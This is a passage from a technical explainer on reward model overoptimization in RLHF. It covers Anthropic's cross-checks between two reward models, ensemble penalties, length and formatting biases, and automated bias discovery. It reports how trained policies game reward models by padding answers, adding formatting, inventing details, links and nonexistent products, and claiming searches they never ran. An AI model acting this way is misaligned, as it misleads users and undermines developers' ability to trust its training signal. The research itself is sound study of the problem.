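Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. By that theorem, light-tailed reward models like those they tested shouldn't overoptimize at all, yet Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization in every proxy. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have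 had heavier tails than the open models.

One of their examples shows how little the proxy's error has to depend on true quality for optimization to fail. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right for every response whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre responses in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. But a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with an error of about three standard deviations than from a response whose quality is 6. As the required score rises, nearly all the responses that reach it are mediocre, and their average quality falls back to 0.

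A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't change which responses the proxy reward model overrates. Correcting the scores requires changing the reward model, for example by training it on new comparisons of the responses it now overrates, or by using several reward models that don't all make the same mistake.

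## Anthropic's assistant (2022): checking one reward model against another

OpenAI could measure overoptimization quickly in 2022 because its experiments had a gold reward model. A developer who trains on human comparisons has no such model, and asking people to judge every version of a policy is slow. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the AI company Anthropic dealt with this problem by checking one reward model's scores against another's and retraining its reward models on fresh comparisons about once a week.

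The comparisons came from crowdworkers hired through Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They chatted with 52-billion-parameter language models, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. A separate dataset covered harmful requests. OpenAI had screened its labelers for agreement with its researchers, but Anthropic only spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Anthropic used this data to train reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

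### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its scores correctly predict how often people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 1 point more than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points more should win 88%. To test this, the researchers grouped held-out comparisons by score difference and counted how often the crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response in each group.

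Calibration is different from accuracy. Doubling all of a reward model's scores wouldn't change its accuracy, because the model would still pick the same winners, but it would now predict 88% agreement for pairs on which only 73% of people agree.

Anthropic's reward models were very well calibrated when trained on the helpfulness data alone. When the data on harmful requests was mixed in, they were slightly underconfident, meaning crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied. Calibration matters for PPO because it lets us convert a gain in score into how often people should prefer the new response. If training raises the score of a typical response by 1 point, people should prefer the new one about 73% of the time. This is guaranteed only for responses like those in the test, but PPO is meant to produce responses that score higher than those.

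When the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated model, so the decline doesn't prove that the high scores were wrong. But it does mean that the reward model gave a less useful training signal to a policy that was already good.

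### Polished answers and honest ones

The researchers also tried the reward models on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model chose the right response 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another laboratory's test. But on three comparisons it confidently preferred a thorough, well-written but misleading response to one that admitted not knowing the answer.

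In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The honest response apologized for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other claimed to have done a search and explained the Electoral College at length, but said there were 270 electors and a candidate needed 250 of them. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model strongly preferred the second response.

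Distribution shift may be part of the explanation, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading response themselves and the reward model was trained only on responses written by language models. The crowdworkers' choices may also have contributed. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but it did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that learns to favor such links correctly predicts the crowdworkers' choices, so it can be well calibrated and still reward a response for looking researched.

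### Two halves of the data

Anthropic adapted the usual test on held-out data to reinforcement learning. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then used PPO to train a policy to earn high scores from one of them, the training reward model. The other, the test reward model, scored the same responses but had no effect on the policy. Since a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of held-out responses from its scores before comparing the two.

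The two reward models agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the training reward model began to give the policy higher scores than the test reward model did, because part of the policy's reward was coming from peculiarities of the training reward model. A gap like this can open while responses are still improving, so it gives an earlier warning than a fall in quality does.

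The researchers repeated the test with policies of all seven sizes. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest test model, even though their training scores had gone up. These runs limited responses to 32 tokens, or a sentence or two, so they would not have revealed any fault that takes more text to exploit.

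### Errors that both reward models share

The test detects only errors on which the two reward models differ. Suppose each score is a sum of three parts:

training score = quality + shared error + the training model's own error

test score = quality + shared error + the test model's own error

PPO trains the policy to raise the training model's score, which can include exploiting that model's errors. It doesn't use the test model's score, so nothing in training pushes the policy to exploit errors that only the test model makes. If the training score rises by 2.0 and the test score by 1.5, about 0.5 of the gain came from errors specific to the training model. The other 1.5 could be all quality, or 0.5 quality and 1.0 error shared by both models, and the two curves would look the same either way. If crowdworkers in both halves of the data preferred responses with broken links, both reward models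 would learn to reward them, and the scores would agree while the policy invented more links.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that correlated errors made the test inconclusive. Some come from the labeling, since the same crowdworkers judged the same kinds of response in both halves of the data. Others can come from the pretrained language model that both reward models were built on.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of pretraining. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one into five reward models, using the same data but different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries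 of Reddit posts, the 25 largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models stopped being interchangeable once one of them was used to choose responses. When a reward model picked the best of n summaries, other reward models with the same pretraining scored its choice higher than those with different pretraining did. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. Training a policy with PPO made the reward models disagree even more, especially with a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues think Anthropic's test may have understated reward hacking because its two reward models had the same pretraining. Their own reward models had far fewer than 52 billion parameters, but the effect did not disappear as size increased within the range they tried.

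Asking people avoids this blind spot. Anthropic had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different points in PPO training, and they liked the later versions less than the scores predicted. Much of the difference arose because the predictions were based on prompts in which other models had written the assistant's earlier turns, whereas the competing policies had written those turns in the crowdworkers' conversations. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to their choices.

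Some of the remaining gap may come from adding up score differences. If response A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, the formula predicts that A will beat C 98% of the time, but real preferences may not add up this way. The rest is presumably error in the reward model. Even this comparison can't detect the crowdworkers' own mistakes.

### Weekly retraining

Anthropic's researchers thought the reward model was unreliable at high scores because it had been trained on too few good responses. To add more, they trained the best policy they could with PPO, had crowdworkers chat with it and compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons.

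This process risked producing less useful comparisons, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, and a reward model learns little from comparing near-identical responses. The researchers therefore gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. The new comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between the original model's responses, 70% when best-of-n had selected the responses (usually from 16), and 67% when the responses came from policies trained with PPO.

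Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the new data. They also preferred its responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Because the new assistant was also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and another on the same number of comparisons, divided equally among responses from the original model, best-of-n selection and PPO policies. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

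The comparison is good evidence that the kind of data mattered, not just the amount. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n, which doesn't require training a policy. The crowdworkers may also have improved over the project, as the researchers suspected, which would have made their later comparisons better regardless of the retraining.

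### How much more rounds should help

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to predict the benefit of repeated retraining. In that law, the gold reward is d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curve is steepest at the start, so if a new reward model lets the policy start again on the steep part, several short moves should gain more than one long move.

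Suppose the policy covers the distance in k rounds, each of length d/k. The total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

so retraining adds β d ln k. With the invented values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy that moves a distance of 4 earns 1.23 in one round. It would earn 2.61 in two rounds, 3.42 in three and 4.00 in four. Each extra round adds less than the one before. The term in α stays the same, so by this account retraining doesn't recover what the policy loses to simple noise in the scores.

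The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round, and that the distances can be added together, with each round starting where the last one ended. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the law fails at very short distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions. The main proxy reward models had 70 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues didn't fit the formula to their results, so only the general pattern can be compared.

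For most methods, improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This partly matches a logarithm, which also flattens, but many other curves flatten too.

The assumptions held up less well. α and β probably changed, because the proxy reward models became more accurate from round to round. The assumption that distances add up was a bigger problem. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, as the formula supposes, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies produced steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the supervised model every round was the most reliable, much as Anthropic had gone back to its initial model.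 Distance then doesn't accumulate, and the benefit comes from a better reward model.

This isn't a decisive refutation, because the formula describes rounds that stop after a short distance. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, and their policies could move more than 200 nats from the supervised model in a single round. Beyond 200 nats, the first round's gold reward turned negative. Shorter rounds might produce a policy that the next round could safely continue from.

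The experiment also separates the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, which Anthropic's first comparison had mixed together. In the fourth round, a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions had no more data than the first round's model, yet the policy trained against it no longer collapsed at high divergence, so fresh comparisons helped by themselves. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked better still, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200 nats.

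### Several reward models at once

Retraining requires new human comparisons every round. A developer can instead use existing comparisons to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward when they disagree. Reward models trained on the same data should give similar scores to responses like those in the data but may differ on unusual ones, so disagreement can indicate that a score is unreliable.

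Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the minimum, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

reward = mean − λ × variance

Suppose three reward models score a response 3, 3 and 0. The mean is 2 and the minimum is 0. The scores differ from the mean by 1, 1 and −2, so the variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. With λ at 0.5, the penalized reward is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The table compares this response with two others.

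| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

PPO would favor the disputed response over the one in the second row under the mean but not under the other two rules. Those two rules do better if the third reward model detected a fault that the others missed. If the low score was the mistake, the minimum discards a good response. As the last row shows, none of the three rules helps if every reward model overrates a response by the same amount, because the variance is zero and the policy gets the full reward.

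The scores must also share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Otherwise, one model may score a response 0 and the others 3 only because their zero points differ. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Coste's result and Google's reply

Coste and colleagues repeated OpenAI's 2022 design with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and each ensemble contained five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in the order of their training data and the initial weights of their final layer. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

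With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with noisy labels. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization. Those that used the mean score overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A policy trained against one reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which considerably lowered its final gold reward.

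Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. This supports the idea behind the method, since the policy without the penalty moved towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. Five reward models did little better than four, so larger ensembles would probably add little.

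Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They also built ensembles of five reward models. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining outperformed ensembles whose members, like Coste's, differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed single reward models. Taking the minimum of the five scores generally worked worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

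None of these ensembles eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained to be helpful overused a few stock answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too wordy when it was for overall quality. In one dialogue, all the reward models gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. If an error like this comes from the preference data, pretraining the reward models differently can't prevent it, because they all learn it from that data.

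The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste's noisy labels were wrong at random, so reward models had no consistent mistake to learn from them. Human comparisons can contain consistent mistakes, such as the crowdworkers' preference for links. An ensemble with different pretraining is also expensive to build, since a developer must pretrain a language model several times.

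### One formula for the three rules

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores. The adversary pays a cost of τ times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original one. The lowest total it can reach, counting both the average score and the cost, is

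reward = −τ ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

where the average runs over the ensemble's scores r. When τ is very large, shifting probability costs too much and the formula gives the mean. When τ is close to zero, shifting is nearly free and it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). For scores of 3, 3 and 0, the results are:

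| τ | Formula | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −8.00 |

The last row shows a fault in the variance penalty. With a large λ, it can give a response a lower reward than any of the reward models did.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the weight of the KL penalty so that developers don't have to tune λ separately, though they note that the two could differ. At the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, while Coste and colleagues used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. A penalty a hundred times stronger might stop the policy from learning anything on which the reward models differ even slightly, and Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments to check this. They also point out that small ensembles measure disagreement poorly. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically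 off by about 71% of the true variance.

### Uncertainty penalties in 2026

Later researchers applied similar penalties in other settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both when members of an ensemble disagree and when human raters do. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but it tested this in GridWorld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves around a grid, rather than on a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty term from the score in best-of-n sampling. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain scores less influence on the advantages in GRPO and reports less reward hacking than with standard GRPO.

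*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that training a policy conservatively on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking once the policy starts learning from its own responses. Such training keeps the policy close to the reference model and is meant to make later reinforcement learning safer. The paper measured uncertainty with an ensemble of three reward models.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested an uncertainty penalty with PPO on a policy about the size of GPT-2, using prompts from Anthropic's public dataset. The experiment used a single reward model with dropout on, rather than an ensemble, so repeated scores of the same response differed. The program scored each response four times and subtracted λ times the standard deviation of the scores. None of the runs compared here had a KL penalty.

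The analysis followed 64 prompts through successive versions of each policy, giving 256 before-and-after pairs per run. It counted a pair as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude model's rating of helpfulness fell.

| Run | Both rose | Reward rose, rating fell | Both fell | Reward fell, rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without the penalty | 26 | 37 | 27 | 30 |
| λ = 0.1 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 28 |
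| λ = 0.5 | 19 | 28 | 28 | 27 |

In the remaining pairs, at least one of the two measures didn't change. The penalty lowered the share of reward hacking from 14.5% to 11.3% with λ at 0.1 and to 10.9% with λ at 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, and Abahana calls the result directional evidence. With λ at 0.5, the number of pairs in which both measures improved also fell, from 26 to 19.

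Without the penalty, the four combinations were about equally common, roughly as they would be if the reward and the rating moved independently. Some of the 37 cases may therefore come from random variation in the ratings, since the Claude model rated each response only once and even a tiny drop counted.

Others were clearly real. In one run with the penalty, the policy first named H&R Block and TurboTax in a response about tax software. A later version recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't exist. The reward model's score went up, while the Claude rating fell from 6 to 2 and a second judge's rating fell from 7 to 4. Dropout is poorly suited to catching such a mistake. The four scores come from one network with the same pretraining and preference data, so they are likely to share even more errors than the members of an ensemble do.

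## The length study (2023): when longer answers earn higher scores

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its reward models learned from the same comparisons, such as scoring a response higher because it is longer. Researchers had often noticed that responses get longer after PPO but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length.

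### Splitting the gain in reward

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair and was instructed to make one unhelpful, so no person judged them.

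To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bin before and after PPO. Suppose short responses score 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, and long ones score 2.0 before and 2.1 after. If the share of long responses rises from 20% to 80%, the policy's average score rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 comes from higher scores at the same length.

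| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at the same length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain at the same length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| That share with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is unreliable because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. The stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, so 15.1% is probably the better estimate. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were near the length limit from the start and had little room to grow.

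One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it made much the same point, then added discomfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the response says:

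reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the response has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, as judged by a panel of OpenAI models that imitates human labelers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
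| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, tens of thousands of comparisons gave no advantage over counting tokens. The judges may favor long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and still did better than the longest of eight SFT responses, which averaged 141. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty was the reason. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so the penalty discourages it, and a policy rewarded for length tends to add description instead.

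### How a weak pattern becomes a strong cue

The preference data favored longer responses only slightly. Always picking the longer response would match the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

To find out why, the researchers tracked the score difference for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs with large differences, the longer response scored higher, including many where the labeler had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy for a reward model to detect and slightly useful on many pairs, whereas detecting a factual error takes knowledge and may help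 on only one.

PPO then amplifies the reward model's bias toward length. Suppose the score is a response's true quality plus 0.01 per token, so 100 tokens of padding raise the score as much as one point of quality. Before training, the policy gives a plain answer 78% of the time, the same answer with 100 tokens of padding 20% of the time, and a better answer of the original length, with one more point of quality, 2% of the time. The padded and better answers both score one point above the plain one. The best policy under a KL penalty therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the padded answer stays ten times as common as the better one. With a KL weight of 0.1, the policy gives the padded answer 91% of the time and the better answer 9% of the time. Its average score rises by 0.78, but its average quality rises by only 0.07.

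Padding is easy to increase because the policy already samples it far more often than it samples a better argument. Rewarding length is therefore an example of causal Goodhart, described earlier.

Whether a reward model favors longer or shorter answers depends on its training data. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short and harmless. PPO against that model did not lengthen responses, although the outputs eventually became strange in other ways.

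### Which countermeasures worked

Changes to PPO helped only a little. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty, and discarding long responses during training. Whenever training succeeded, responses were still longer than the SFT model's, and none of these policies beat standard PPO. The length penalty prevented the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut the average response from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred these responses to standard PPO's only 44% of the time.

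Changing the preference data had larger and less predictable effects. One method removed pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. On Stack, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time.

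Another method added pairs in which the losing response answered a different prompt, so that the reward model had to learn relevance. This weakened the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Like the other methods, though, it did not work on every dataset. The resulting policy beat standard PPO on Stack (58% win rate), roughly tied with it on WebGPT (49%) and lost to it on RLCD (44%).

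### Do people simply want longer answers?

Longer answers can explain more, and people often choose them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, across about 50,000 human comparisons from a public chatbot site. If users want longer answers, a reward model should score them higher.

Averages can't show whether people like length itself or the information that usually comes with it, because the longer responses may also have been more informative. A better test varies length and content separately. For example, people should choose a padded copy of an answer over the original only if they like length for its own sake. Either way, a user who wants a correct answer should prefer a short correct one to a long wrong one, so a reward model that scores the long wrong one higher is relying on a misleading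 cue.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this last comparison. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, except in some safety cases, where an uncensored model wrote the incorrect one. GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones.

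The reward model with the best overall result scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%. In one example, another reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised it to 4.66.

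These results show that reward models gave style enough weight to override correctness, which is hard to defend as a human preference. They don't measure how much people like length itself, since nobody asked people to choose between padded and unpadded copies of an answer. The Stack result also suggests that style can outweigh correctness, though language models did the judging.

Newer reward models do much better on the hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of open reward models. A version trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5%, and smaller models in the series, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, score between 54.8% and 67.9%.

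Removing a reward model's preference for long answers can also create a preference for short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. An older reward model was at chance when it compared the original answers with incorrect ones, but it usually scored the expanded answers above the incorrect ones. Several recent models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse on the expanded answers than on the originals, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

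### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting works as a cue in the same way. Zhang and colleagues collected responses that contained a feature such as bold text or a list, removed only that feature, and compared the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature 89.5% of the time for bold text, 86.75% for emojis, and 75.75% for lists. One conventional reward model scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time but the emoji version only 15% of the time. A list can make an answer easier to read, so a rate above 50% isn't always a mistake. But a policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve an argument.

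A reward model can learn to favor formatting from very little data. The researchers removed formatted responses from a preference dataset and added pairs that differed only in formatting. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Policies trained with PPO against a reward model biased this way used more bold text and lists than policies trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses. PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so when the policy starts using more formatting, PPO has more formatted responses to reinforce.

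Deleting every pair with formatting removed 57% of the original data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and fitted their sum to the comparisons. An extra term in the loss pushed the correlation between formatting and the quality score towards zero. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

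### When a correction moves the bias

In the invented example, a length penalty of 0.01 per token would leave exactly the true quality. But real reward models' scores don't rise with length at a known, constant rate, and they also depend on other cues. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a Skywork-V2 reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty.

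The reward model's other biases may explain which behaviors training favored. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model and four others, and all five scored a wrong answer lower when it opened by admitting uncertainty. Hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty increases the reward for leaving them out.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the harm appears only in responses that the policy learns to write later. They examined 30 published corrections and found none with the evidence needed to rule out either problem. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward and checking the responses for length, confidence and flattery as well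 as accuracy.

Some corrections work inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged its internal activations separately for verbose and concise correct answers, took the difference between the averages, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed a score. This narrowed the score gap between the two kinds of answer, both in the older model that favored long answers and in newer ones that penalized them, without reducing accuracy on the original answers. The same method did not correct for flattery. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward model's final layer and chooses which corrections to apply to each new dataset. Both methods require someone to name the possible biases first.

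### Finding biases automatically

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to search for biases that nobody had named. Their program works as follows:

1. Several models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores and proposes features that seem to earn high scores.
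3. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible.
4. The program keeps features that raise the reward model's score but that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to reject.
5. A language model proposes variations on the best candidates, and the program tests those too.

They applied the search to an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model that led a standard reward-model benchmark at the time. It produced 17 candidates, and 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was putting three spaces between words. The program found this after a typo in one sampled answer led it to test spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The first two lowered the score, but extra spaces raised it.

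A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding specific invented details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that size implies that people would choose the invented version 93% of the time, but the judge chose it 16% of the time.

The search misses some biases. It found candidates in only 7 of 20 topics, and when the researchers planted biases, the first step often missed features that appeared in almost none or almost all of the sampled answers. A bias in the reward model also doesn't always reach the policy. For example, PPO can't reinforce triple spaces if the policy never writes them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from pairs of responses that the reward model and people rank differently, and tests possible explanations by editing the responses.

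### Forecasting the effect of an edit

A developer who edits a reward model usually has to run reinforcement learning to find out how the edit affects the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predicted this effect from samples of the current policy. They scored 16 responses to each of 200 prompts with both the old and the edited reward models. For each prompt, they calculated the covariance between a feature of the responses, such as the number of headings, and the change in score.

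The reasoning follows from how training reweights responses. If the edit changes a response's score by Δr, a small amount of training multiplies its probability by about 1 + ηΔr, where η depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the average of a feature f changes by approximately

η × (average of fΔr − average of f × average of Δr) = η × Cov(f, Δr)

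Suppose a developer lowers the reward for headings, and the policy's four sampled responses to a prompt change as follows:

| Headings | Tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 260 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 240 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 300 | −0.3 |

The change in score has a covariance of −0.5 with the number of headings and −7 with the number of tokens. So the policy should write fewer headings and shorter responses, even though the edit wasn't about length.

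To test the method, the researchers trained reward models that gave more or less reward than the original for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and resource lists. They fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. In the main analysis, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they agreed across starting policies, and they explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. A simpler forecast, based on how much the score dropped when a feature was deleted, explained 50%. For length alone, the covariance forecast explained 84% and the simpler one 7%. Under a rule set in advance, the researchers excluded two of the eight edits from the analysis because they made responses grow until 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit.

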